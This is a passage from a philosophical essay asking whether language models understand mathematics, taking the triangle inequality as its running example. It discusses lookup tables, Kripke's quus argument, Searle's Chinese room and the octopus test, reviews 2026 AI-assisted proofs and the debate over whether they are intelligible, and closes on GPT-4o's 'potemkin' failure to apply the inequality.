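But most people who talk to a language model want to know what its good answers show about the system, not to offer a definition. For that purpose, it matters whether a complete lookup table could actually be producing the answers. Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, grants that Block is right in principle and then calculates how long the table could last in practice. Even if every part of the universe stored information as densely as physics could conceivably allow, it would hold fewer than 10²⁰⁰ bits, and a machine that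 had memorised its answers would run out of them after about 140 words. If this estimate is too low by a thousand orders of magnitude, the machine would run out after 800 words.

A later calculation in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) also allowed for the time signals need to cross such an enormous memory. A larger memory holds more answers but takes longer to search. With the best possible memory size, a memorizing machine could keep up a spoken conversation for about 27 seconds.

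A table could have gaps, and Shieber's earlier article explains how to detect such a table. If a machine replies sensibly to three quarters of a thousand questions chosen at random, the chance that it could handle fewer than half of all possible questions is about 1 in 10²⁷. A table that covers a negligible fraction of the possible questions would fail almost at once.

The words "at random" are essential. Requests to prove the triangle inequality and to explain it to a child are among the most predictable anyone could make about the theorem, and a table with a few thousand entries could answer them very well. Block himself suggests a hybrid machine, with a modest stock of stored conversations and a bag of tricks for everything else. This is a much more realistic worry than Aunt Bertha, and the size calculation rules it out only if the questions are unusual enough.

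### What compression does and doesn't imply

A language model has billions or trillions of parameters, so it can't contain a table with 10⁴⁷⁰ entries, or any appreciable part of one. If it replies sensibly to a wide range of unpredictable messages, it must work out most of its replies from something much smaller. Some philosophers argue that we can explain how a program could be so compact only by supposing that it contains abstract concepts and some capacity to reason. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports this argument in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). He finds it extremely interesting but is reluctant to endorse it, since it would make a machine's small size the reason it has a mind.

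Block also objects that anyone who adds a condition about size has conceded his point, because a program's size is a fact about its insides, not its answers. He doesn't think compactness is enough either. A computer that simulated all the particles in a philosopher's body could type out the philosopher's replies without storing any of them in advance, but Block thinks it still wouldn't be doing philosophy.

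A compact system has found some regularity in its data, but its compactness doesn't show that it has found the right one. For example, a table of which triples of whole-number lengths up to 1,000 make a triangle has a billion entries. We can replace it with the rule that the longest length must be less than the sum of the other two. The rule that the longest length must be less than twice the second longest is just as compact. It correctly accepts 3, 4 and 5, correctly rejects 2, 3 and 6, and gives the right answer for about three quarters of randomly chosen lengths. But it also accepts 2, 5 and 8, which don't make a triangle.

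Cameron Yetman's *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes systems that fall between a strict lookup table and a general rule. A strict English–French table that lists "cat" and "kitten" has no entry for "kitty". A looser system might compare words by their pairs of neighbouring letters. "Kitty" has more in common with "kitten" than with "cat", so the system would correctly answer *chaton*. Yetman argues that such a system is no longer a lookup table in the relevant sense, because it has stored features of the words and uses them to handle new cases. That seems right, but the features can be poor ones, since the same method also translates "kitchen" as *chaton*.

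An experiment with the board game Othello gives evidence that at least one network does more than look up answers in a table. Yetman describes how Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-type model on transcripts of games, without showing it a board or stating the rules. In one version they removed a quarter of the possible games from the training data. They then had the model continue ordinary games, including many positions it couldn't have met in training, and 99.98% of its moves were legal. A network may also change its method during training. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) cites a study in which a network first memorised sums in clock arithmetic (where 9 + 5 is 2), then learned a general procedure, and finally dropped what it had memorised. Neither result shows what a large model does with a theorem that appears thousands of times in its training text, which it could reproduce from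 memory.

### Plus, quus and the quiangle inequality

So far we have taken for granted that enough well-chosen answers could show which rule a system follows. Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein contains a famous argument that they can't. (Kripke doesn't endorse the argument himself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, he presents it as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke".)

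In an example from Kripke, someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant *quus*. If both numbers are below 57, x quus y is the same as x + y, and otherwise it is 5, so the person should have answered 5. Kripke admits that the suggestion is mad, but every sum the person had done before fits quus as well as it fits plus. The sceptic asks what fact about the person makes it true that they meant plus.

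We can do the same to the triangle inequality. Call this the quiangle inequality:

d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) quus d(B, C).

The quiangle inequality agrees with the triangle inequality for distances below 57. But three towns can be 60, 70 and 80 kilometres apart. Since 60 quus 70 is 5, and 80 is more than 5, someone who believed the quiangle inequality would have to say that three such towns can't exist.

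One question about large distances would reveal that this person believes the quus version of the inequality, but the sceptic can then raise the number above which quus differs from plus. If that number is 10¹⁰⁰, every triangle that anyone has ever discussed fits both versions.

The sceptic can also reinterpret the words of a proof, because a proof, like a list of examples, is finite. A proof is stated for every triangle at once, but the person who wrote "for any triangle" may have meant any triangle with sides below the limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that general instructions are as open to deviant readings as the cases they are supposed to govern, and *Explaining away Kripke's Wittgenstein* notes that a sceptic could raise such a hypothesis about any of a speaker's words.

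Kripke's argument is about people. The sceptic allows you perfect memory and complete knowledge of your own mind, and still maintains that nothing there settles whether you mean plus. Your dispositions don't settle it either, because they are finite, and some numbers are too long for you to have any disposition to add. Kripke also rejects the suggestions that you contain a machine whose operations embody addition and that meaning plus has its own special feel. If the argument works, looking inside a language model or a mathematician wouldn't show that either means plus, so the argument gives us no reason to treat them differently.

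Some authors think that the solution Kripke's Wittgenstein gives to the rule-following paradox reveals a difference between people and machines. On this solution, 125 is the correct answer to 68 + 57 because it holds up in a community whose members check and correct one another. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) concludes that a machine can match the patterns of arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because it has no place in such a practice. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) draw the contrast a little more cautiously. They say that a model under test is compared only with an unchanging list of judgements about fixed cases, rather than being held to an ongoing practice as a speaker is. How strong these arguments are depends on whether mathematical understanding is social.

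Barman and colleagues also found that models trained on addition were nearly perfect on sums about as long as those in their training data, but that their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. A person who knows how to add will also make more mistakes as the numbers get longer, but we would expect a gradual decline. These models had learned something rather like quus, with the limit near the longest training sums, which makes quus seem less far-fetched. No test can satisfy Kripke's sceptic, but testing models on sums much longer than those they were trained on can at least rule out the deviant rules that networks actually learn.

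### Searle's Chinese room

Searle's thought experiment, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes along with dozens of replies, goes as follows.

1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits alone in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions in English.
2. People outside pass in strings of Chinese symbols. These are questions, but Searle doesn't know that.
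3. The book tells him which symbols to pass back, going only by their shapes. What he passes back are good answers.
4. The people outside conclude that someone in the room understands Chinese. Searle doesn't understand a word of it.
5. A computer that ran the same program would do just what Searle did. So no computer understands Chinese merely because it runs the program.

The room illustrates a more general argument that running a program is never enough for having a mind. According to the argument, programs work on symbols by their form (syntax), while minds have thoughts that are about something (semantics), and syntax alone is never enough for semantics.

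The instructions need not be a lookup table. They can be as ingenious as you like, and Searle can even use a language model. Suppose that he carries out its arithmetic by hand and ends up passing out a proof of the triangle inequality in Chinese. He may well know the theorem, but he would have no idea that he had just proved it. (A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs at least that many multiplications per token, so at one multiplication a second the first token would take Searle more than 3,000 years.)

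According to the **systems reply**, the whole system understands Chinese, and Searle is only one part of it, like the processor in a computer. Block, who was among the first to press this reply, makes a much narrower objection than Searle's. He denies that a lookup table could be intelligent, but he doesn't accept that the room shows the same about programs in general.

Searle answers that he could memorise the instructions and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head and walk out of the room. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know which Chinese word means "hamburger".

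Several philosophers deny that Searle would be the whole system. If we ask him in Chinese how tall he is or what he had for breakfast, the answer will come from the program and have nothing to do with his actual height or breakfast. David Cole and others conclude that if anything there understands Chinese, it is a second mind in Searle's head, whose thoughts he could no more report than a stranger's. The physicist Roger Penrose finds such a disembodied understanding very implausible. He may be right, but Searle's argument was supposed to establish that there is no understanding in the room, and his own ignorance of Chinese establishes only that he doesn't understand it.

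Defenders of the **robot reply** concede that a computer shut in a room doesn't know what a hamburger is. People know because they have seen, made and eaten hamburgers. If the computer were in a robot with cameras and arms, its symbols could come to refer to things in the world.

Searle answers that a camera only supplies more symbols. He imagines himself in the room with a tape that prints long strings of digits from the camera, and a book that includes rules for using them. To him, the digits are just extra work. Jerry Fodor replied that this shows only that a man shuffling paper is the wrong kind of link between a symbol and a hamburger, and leaves open whether another kind would work. Searle argues in the same way against the suggestion that the program could simulate a Chinese speaker's brain, neuron by neuron. He imagines himself opening and closing valves in a vast arrangement of water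 pipes, and says that obviously neither he nor the pipes understand Chinese. He does think brains are machines that understand, but because of their biological powers and not because of any program.

Kim, in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, argues that the room is persuasive because it relies on a 1980 picture of AI, in which programmers wrote fixed rules for symbols that bore no relation to one another. A trained language model has no such rulebook, and its words are related to one another, as on Wright's map. This doesn't refute Searle, and Kim doesn't claim it does, because the model's calculations are still formal and a patient person could still carry them out on paper. But Kim is probably right that we have no clear intuition about a man who spends 3,000 years on each token. The philosopher David Chalmers parodies the argument itself by reasoning that recipes are purely syntactic, that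 syntax isn't sufficient for crumbliness, and that following a recipe therefore can't produce a crumbly cake. A running program, like a baked cake, is a physical thing with causes and effects, and we can't infer what it can do from the fact that its instructions are formal.

### The octopus, and contact with triangles

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published an argument aimed at language models. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at spotting patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies to A. It then cuts the cable and replies to A in B's place.

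This works for small talk. When A describes a new coconut catapult, the octopus can send back the kind of praise B used to send. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't help. Bender and Koller conclude that a system that learns only from the form of language can't learn its meaning, because meaning links language to something outside it.

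Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller do not object to programs as such. Their octopus lacks experience of the islands, so their argument does not apply to a system that has cameras or that learned from pictures as well as text. They also predicted a failure, which makes their claim much easier to test. They thought that to cope with unfamiliar messages, a system without meaning "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs", as Yetman quotes them. The Othello model is a good reason to doubt this, since it coped with unfamiliar positions that it had certainly not memorised.

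If words get their meaning only from contact with the things they stand for, it is hard to explain how even human mathematicians understand the triangle inequality, because nobody can see or touch an inequality or a number. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised this problem about mathematical knowledge in 1973, and no answer has won general acceptance.

One response is that mathematical words get their meaning from their role in reasoning. Knowing what "distance" means in the abstract setting consists of knowing the axioms and being able to draw conclusions from them. David Hilbert reportedly said that one should be able to replace "points, lines and planes" in geometry with "tables, chairs and beer mugs". If this view is right, the octopus has nearly everything it needs. Unlike a text about bears, a page of mathematics contains much of what it is about: definitions, deductions, and worked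 examples with their answers. A clever enough reader could learn from such pages to do whatever the symbols are used for.

This view has difficulties. Barman and colleagues note that Michael Dummett worked out a theory linking use and truth only for logical words such as "and" and "or", and that extending it is complicated. Searle would add that formal rules don't determine their own interpretation. For example, the axioms for distance hold for towns on a map, for routes through a grid of streets and for words that differ in a few letters. A mathematician can reply that this generality is the whole attraction of the axioms, and that understanding the abstract concept means seeing that it doesn't matter which of these we have in mind.

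The opposing view is that geometry depends on space, and that we grasp it by drawing or imagining figures. Immanuel Kant used this theorem as an example in the *Critique of Pure Reason*. He says that we never derive it from the general concepts of line and triangle, and that we need intuition, roughly our capacity to picture figures in space. Euclid's proof gives him some support, since its third step relies on the diagram. Pupils also learn something from Poincaré's stretched thread that they couldn't get from a definition. If Kant is right, a model that has only read about triangles is missing what makes it a theorem about triangles.

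This claim is too strong if it is about proof, but more plausible if it is about understanding. A formal proof uses no figure, and nobody needs to picture the distance between "cat" and "dot". But a person who could manipulate the axioms without seeing what they had to do with walking to a shop would be missing something, and few teachers would be satisfied with that.

It is less clear that a text-only model must be missing it. Yetman reports an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick tested a text-only model on colours, which it had never seen. They gave it sixty examples pairing the numerical codes of colours with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and then asked it to name colours from elsewhere. The right name was among its top three guesses 34% of the time, compared with 13% when they scrambled the pairs. It did just as well (36%) when they shifted all the pairs systematically,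 which changed the individual pairings but kept the relations among the colours. So text had taught the model something about how colours are arranged. The scores are low, and knowing how red is related to orange isn't the same as seeing red, but most of what there is to know about distances is how things are arranged.

### The feeling of insight

Searle came to describe his conclusion in terms of consciousness, and some of his allies think consciousness was always the real issue. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argues that even a robot whose symbols were firmly connected to the world might lack the feeling of understanding. Mathematicians know this feeling. Someone who has checked the algebra of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and then sees why a vector's shadow on a line can't be longer than the vector has an experience that more checking would not have produced. If understanding is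 that experience, a model that has no experiences doesn't understand, however good its explanations are.

People who are wrong can also feel that they understand. Poincaré wrote about mathematical ideas that came to him suddenly and with complete certainty, and he warned that this certainty is often deceptive but feels just as vivid when it is. Mathematicians discover the error only when they try to write down the proof. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it convinced other mathematicians for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found the mistake. Presumably many of them had felt that they understood why the theorem was true. A student who writes |x − y| ≤ |x| − |y| may have the same feeling until they try x = 3 and y = 5, which gives 2 ≤ −2.

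These cases show only that the feeling isn't enough for understanding. It could still be necessary, but we would need a reason to think so, and our ordinary practice doesn't provide one. Teachers mark what students can do without asking whether they had the feeling. An experienced mathematician may apply the triangle inequality ten times in a morning without feeling anything in particular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who hears "what is the sum of 5 and 7?" and answers 12, but whose conscious experience is that of hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. It would be odd to say that this person had misunderstood the question.

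Kim suggests that "understanding" covers several things that can occur separately: having internal representations that match the structure of the subject, having some access to one's own internal states, and having the experience. The man in the Chinese room has experience but almost no grasp of Chinese, while a language model might have a good deal of the structure and no experience. Two people may therefore not disagree about the model even if one says that it doesn't understand the triangle inequality because it feels nothing, and the other says that it does because it can find the mistake in a false version.

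### What would change a critic's mind

Evidence about how a model arrives at its answers could persuade Block. He would want to know whether it applies general principles or only repeats things that people have written. Researchers can investigate this by asking questions that nobody could have prepared for, or by examining the model's internal workings, which was impractical in 1981 but is now possible to some extent. Because Block never says how rich the processing must be, a sympathetic reader and a hostile one could still disagree about what the same findings show.

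Bender and Koller predict that a system that learned only from text will fail at problems it wasn't prepared for, so success on such problems counts against them. For the triangle inequality, a suitable test would be something like the lighthouse problem, if the system had not encountered it or a close variant before. Their argument doesn't cover systems that also learn from images or from acting in the world, so the success of those systems can't refute it, and it gives no reason to doubt that they understand.

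Nothing would persuade Kripke's sceptic, about a model or about anyone else.

Searle's view is the hardest to satisfy. He agrees that it would be reasonable to say a robot understood if it behaved exactly like a person, but only until we learned that a computer was running it. After that, neither its answers nor any discovery about its internal computations would count as evidence of understanding, because he thinks computation is only syntax. To overturn his conclusion, someone would have to show that syntax can be enough for meaning, or that a running computer is more than syntax. Someone who thinks understanding requires conscious insight would need evidence that the model is conscious, which a proof of the triangle inequality doesn't provide, however well the model explains it.

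## The view that mathematical understanding is something people share

The arguments so far have been about one mind or machine at a time. Another view starts from mathematicians as a group. On this view, the purpose of a proof is to help people understand an idea, and a correct proof that nobody can follow doesn't achieve this. The view is older than language models, but it became much more pressing in 2026, when AI systems began to settle famous problems with proofs that hardly anyone could follow.

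### Thurston's question

The Fields medalist William Thurston set out this view in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, recalls that Thurston began by asking how mathematicians advance human understanding, rather than just how they prove theorems. Thurston thought they succeed if people come to think more clearly about mathematics, and that they do not have to meet "some abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs".

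In the 1970s Thurston proved a series of strong theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject. He partly blamed his own papers, which were written in a form that few readers had the background to absorb. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces he put far more effort into passing on his ways of thinking, and that subject grew.

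Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976 by having a computer check well over a thousand cases. Thurston thought the proof caused controversy because people still wanted to understand why the theorem was true, though few seriously doubted it.

A computer proof of the triangle inequality can be unsatisfying in the same way. A computer can quickly confirm that |x + y| ≤ |x| + |y| for all 4,004,001 pairs of whole numbers x and y between −1,000 and 1,000. This proves the inequality for those numbers, but not for 1,001, let alone for vectors, and nobody who watched the program run would learn that squaring gets rid of the absolute value signs.

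### Two proofs that nobody had read

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids such as water and air. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a smooth flow can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On 3 September 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) warned that an AI-generated solution might arrive in a form that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". Such an outcome would be close to what happened to foliations.

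Five days later, OpenAI announced a proof that flows can break down. According to Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, about ten thousand software agents produced it in 88 hours. The proof consists of a 166-page text and 616,000 lines of Lean. When Gamburd wrote, soon after the announcement, nobody had publicly said they had read the whole text.

Even a careful reader of those pages might not learn what Lean had checked. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one.

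An announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spread, went further in the same direction. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the hypothesis and a more general version of it with the company's model Claude. He published a four-page note and a Lean archive, but no written proof for people to read. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counts 175,187 files and about 17 million lines in the archive. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

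Rubinstein's checks finished the next day without errors. Every file compiled, the theorems rested only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written checker agreed. So mathematicians knew within about a day that the hypothesis was true. But ten days after the announcement, Pagel (2026) wrote in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that still no human had read the 17 million lines.

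The proof's famous length was partly a joke, though. Alpöge had said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, but *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later took this back, that the real figure was about 60,000, and that he guessed most of the material was unnecessary. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length.

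People had also started trying to understand the argument. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein had a 265-page guide to the proof of the original hypothesis, written with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements but doesn't prove any of them outright. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians came to hear Jack Thorne speak about the proof in Cambridge, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Nobody had read the archive, but people were beginning to learn some of the ideas in the proof.

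### What an unread proof lacks

Alpöge's archive certainly meets the logician's definition of a proof. David Hilbert defined a proof as a sequence of formal statements, each an axiom or derived from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Nesterov (2026) writes in *Can AI truly prove anything?* that, as far as he knows, no mathematician has ever tried to publish an article written strictly this way.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede say that proof is special because it lets you, in principle, check a theorem yourself instead of taking an expert's word for it. They argue that a proof can do this only if it is intelligible, so that people can grasp it, and shareable, so that they can pass its ideas on.

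Proofs in journals have gaps and small mistakes. Philosophers usually explain why these proofs still succeed by saying that they could in principle be turned into formal proofs. On this view, formal proof is the ideal and intelligibility is a convenience. De Toffoli and Duede think the many formal proofs now produced by machines are a reason to reconsider that ideal. On their account, a correct derivation that nobody understands falls short of what a proof should be.

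Such a derivation may not leave us relying on somebody's word. Rubinstein didn't have to trust Alpöge or Claude. He ran the checks on his own university's computers and published the scripts so that anyone could repeat them. He still had to trust the checking programs, but that is more like trusting a calculator than trusting a witness. However, he couldn't learn from the checks why the hypothesis is true. I think De Toffoli and Duede's case is stronger if it rests on Thurston's point about what mathematics is for rather than on self-reliance.

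Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, also argue that machine proofs lack something, but their concern is justification. They claim that a proof from a language model can't by itself give proper mathematical justification, however reliable the model becomes. They compare such a proof with the Miller–Rabin test, which checks whether a large number is prime by trying randomly chosen numbers against it. A number that isn't prime passes each trial with a probability of at most 1/4, so its chance of passing fifty is below 1 in 10³⁰. A long human proof is far more likely than that to contain a mistake, yet mathematicians don't count the test as a proof, so they must want more from a proof than reliability.

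Tanswell and Berg use a version of the quus problem to argue that a model's proofs are like this test. A model learns from finitely many examples, which can't rule out that it has learned that 2 + 2 is 4 except on the 1,389th line of a proof, where it is 5. Human beings also learn from finitely many examples, but they share a biology and a culture, and long experience shows that they rarely diverge in this way. Tanswell and Berg think we have no such assurance about models, which they compare to an alien intelligence.

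Lean would catch the mistake on line 1,389. Tanswell and Berg reply that if a model translates an ordinary proof into Lean, the translation could go wrong, and Lean might approve a proof of something else. The paper Torres summarises suggests this is a real danger. But Alpöge published no written proof, so there was nothing for a translation to misrepresent. People only had to check that the final theorems were stated correctly in Lean, and Rubinstein's page sets out five of them with an explanation. The remaining worry is that we are relying on a computer, as with the four-colour theorem, and Tanswell and Berg acknowledge that mathematicians have largely come to accept that.

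David Bessis, a mathematician who left research to found a machine-learning company, is more interested in what happens to mathematics after a theorem has been proved. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, written before either of the two big proofs, he says that the hard part of his best work was finding the right definitions, and that the theorems were fairly easy after that. He argues that for centuries mathematicians could reward people for solving hard problems because hardly anyone could solve one without inventing a good concept. AI breaks this connection because it can prove the theorem without inventing the concept.

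Bessis objects that unintelligible proofs don't add to mathematics in a way that others can build on. His example is a Lean version of Maryna Viazovska's work on packing spheres, about 200,000 lines long, that the start-up Math Inc generated automatically. The maintainers of Lean's standard library were unhappy with it because a library needs general definitions and reusable results, which somebody would still have to extract. The squaring proof is reusable in this sense, since most of it works for vectors when xy is replaced by ⟨u, v⟩, but nobody could adapt a list of four million checked pairs that way.

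But theorems can be useful before anyone understands their proofs. Pagel points out that a century's worth of theorems start by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and all of these now hold without the assumption. Idrissi, who broadly agrees with Thurston, accepts that knowing a statement is true can be enormously valuable, but he would consider the work unfinished if he still didn't see why it was true.

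### Results that people have digested

In other cases, people have understood what a machine found. The Jacobian conjecture concerned maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volumes near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the first. In July 2026 Alpöge disproved this for three or more dimensions, using a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable.

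A counterexample like this can be checked by multiplying out the determinant and finding two different points that the map sends to the same place, without a 60,000-page text. Tao noted that month, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, that it is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find it. As with the number q in the short proof of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, anyone can see that the example works. The interesting question is where it could have come from, and digesting a result means answering questions like that.

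The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is a better comparison with the Riemann hypothesis, because settling it took a proof. It implies that answering a yes-or-no question on most random inputs doesn't take an ordinary computer exponentially more reads of the data than a quantum computer. Early in November, a research system built by the start-up Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found a proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have gone through it and understood it.

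Mathematicians can sometimes share the key ideas of a proof in a phone call. On the day of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published their own results about breakdown in related fluid equations, also with significant help from AI. Buckmaster explained key ideas of the argument to Tao (2026) by phone. One starts with a flow and adds a small, localised, rapidly varying correction. The slower parts of the flow amplify the correction exponentially, until it dominates the flow just in time for the next correction. The human mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed this approach over several years.

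By 20 November, Tao (2026) could list three new results in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, in decreasing order of how "digested" they were. The first was a human-readable proof about fluids without friction, and the last was on the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge worked on both with a great deal of AI assistance. Whether people can read a machine-assisted proof evidently depends a good deal on how much work someone has put into making it readable, as well as on the machine.

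### Gowers's question

In August 2026, before any of the big proofs, Timothy Gowers surveyed what AI had achieved in mathematics. Gamburd quotes him as saying that most of the successes were counterexamples, which models found by drawing on broad knowledge and trying approaches that people would have thought unlikely to work. Gowers said he was waiting for theorems proved by methods that are "new and surprising but that with hindsight come to seem beautiful and natural".

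The words "with hindsight" make this a fair demand, because they only require someone to show, once the method is known, that a person with the right idea might have been led to it. The number q meets the demand on a small scale. It looks arbitrary until one sees it as the lowest point of a parabola, or as a shadow, and after that it is hard to imagine choosing anything else. The check of four million pairs will never look more natural than it does now. In *If math is more than proof*, the mathematics communicator Grant Sanderson (2026) wants universities to give academic credit for showing how someone might have been led to a method, which he calls "motivated explanation".

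The idea of repeated corrections for the Navier–Stokes problem already seems natural to experts, but people came up with it. Gamburd notes that nobody has yet applied Gowers's test to OpenAI's 166 pages. It is too early to say for the Riemann hypothesis.

A pass would show that people had understood the method. It would be weaker evidence about the model, which could have found a natural method by luck, though luck would be a poor explanation if this happened repeatedly. A failure wouldn't settle much either, because what seems natural depends on what readers already know. Many good mathematicians, for example, found square roots of negative numbers absurd for a couple of centuries.

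### Three claims that are easy to confuse

After the Riemann proof, people often said that nobody understood it. This could mean that people don't yet understand the proof, that the model doesn't, or both. These claims need separate evidence. A printed copy of the *Elements* contains a proof of the triangle inequality that millions of people have understood, but the book itself doesn't understand it. Bessis, on the other hand, announced what he considers his best theorem on the last slide of a talk and never wrote out the proof. He understood the proof but hadn't shared it with anyone.

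Thurston's argument, and De Toffoli and Duede's, support only the claim about people. They concern what is wrong with a theorem that mathematicians can't yet explain to one another, and don't settle what went on in the machine. People have understood the triangle inequality since Euclid at the latest. If a model proves it by Euclid's method, people can readily understand and share the proof, so neither argument gives any reason to deny that the model understands it. Gamburd's ranking of proofs is also about people, since it depends on how much of each proof a human mind has followed.

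Tanswell and Berg come closer to the claim about the model. They are sympathetic to the idea that a model which writes "we need to show" has no plan and is only imitating people who have one. But their main argument is that we can't be sure a model has the same concepts as we do, which is weaker than saying it lacks them.

Bessis is the only one of these authors who argues that if people don't understand a proof, nothing does. He thinks that mathematical symbols get their meaning from human brains, and he calls unintelligible mathematics "literally meaningless" for as long as brains are the only hardware that can make sense of it. But he also says that there is nothing magical about the brain, and he expects machines to make sense of mathematics one day. As evidence that they can't yet, he wrote in early 2026 that their ability to turn a raw formal proof into good library mathematics barely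 exceeded zero. Sernau and Claude's much shorter Riemann proof, which also has a "readable edition" of about 300,000 lines, suggests that this is changing, though people directed the work and a short proof can still be obscure.

### Does the view rule machines out?

One could object that this view makes understanding human by definition. Tanswell and Berg warn against changing the standard so that no AI could ever do mathematics, simply on the grounds that only humans can do it. The objection doesn't apply to De Toffoli and Duede's demand, because a machine can satisfy it, as the Aaronson–Ambainis proof did once experts had understood it. The demand can also count against human work. The classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages by many authors, and no single person can take in all of it.

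The complaint does apply to anyone who goes from "a proof should be intelligible to people" to "only people understand proofs". That step needs its own argument, because without one they would be concluding that a model doesn't understand the triangle inequality before asking it any questions.

The mathematician Daniel Litt has raised the possibility that the understanding of a machine's proof lies partly in the model's weights (its parameters), though he finds this unsatisfying. One possible reason is that nobody can learn the proof by owning a copy of the weights. Nesterov makes a similar point about chess programs, which beat every human player even though no one can look at the numbers inside them and explain the insight that wins the game.

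This is a good reason for mathematicians to be dissatisfied, but a weak reason to deny that the model understands, since we can't read a proof off a mathematician's neurons either. On Avigad's ability account, understanding depends on what the model can go on to do with the theorem. It is less clear what "the model" is when ten thousand agents have worked on a proof for 88 hours. Each agent presumably dealt with only a small part, so none may ever have had the whole argument in view. In that respect they would resemble the many mathematicians who worked on the classification.

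The most constructive reply is that a model can meet Thurston's demand by teaching. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* argues that people have always coped with complexity by inventing better abstractions, which is how undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics, and that AI will be able to compress its discoveries for us in the same way. Rubinstein's guide, with its thirteen gaps, is an early attempt. Idrissi, who uses models heavily in his research, is unimpressed by their mathematical writing so far because he finds that they spend paragraphs on elementary details and hide the key point in a turn of phrase.

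Models can already explain the triangle inequality well enough to teach it. If a child learns from a model why a detour is never shorter, one more person understands, and Thurston should count that as progress. The child could have learned it from a book, and we wouldn't say that the book understood. But unlike a book, a model has to produce an answer when the child asks whether the same thing is true of bus fares.

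## Whether a model can explain a concept and still fail to use it

A child who asks about bus fares is checking whether someone who can explain an idea can also apply it. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, failed a similar check on the triangle inequality. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) includes this case among its examples of concepts that a model can explain but not use.

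### GPT-4o's impossible triangle

Researchers first asked GPT-4o what the triangle inequality theorem is, and it answered, "The sum of two sides must exceed the third side." They then gave it two sides of a triangle, 7 and 2, and asked for a possible length for the remaining side. It answered 4, which is wrong because 2 + 4 is less than 7.

The missing side must be longer than the difference of the other two and shorter than their sum, so any number between 5 and 9 would have been right. With 4, the two short sides add up to only 6, which is less than the long side of 7.

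GPT-4o only stated the theorem here. Nobody asked it to prove the theorem or explain it to a ten-year-old, so the case is weaker evidence than it may seem about a model that can do those things. The question also included the instruction "Provide only the single number", which kept GPT-4o from writing out any working, since it isn't a reasoning model. Some people would blurt out a wrong number under the same rule, though many of them would notice the mistake a moment later.

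The model's statement of the theorem also omits the word "any". Euclid's proposition is about *any* two sides, and readers who know the theorem will supply the word without noticing. Someone who read the statement literally could add the two given sides, see that 9 is more than 4, and stop there. A pupil could easily check one sum instead of three, so this mistake is not obviously alien to people.

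### Keystones and potemkins

Mancoridis and colleagues are interested in such failures because of what they imply about exams. A teacher could ask about endless triples of lengths but has time for only a few. They argue that exams still work because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one example is enough to expose the mistake.

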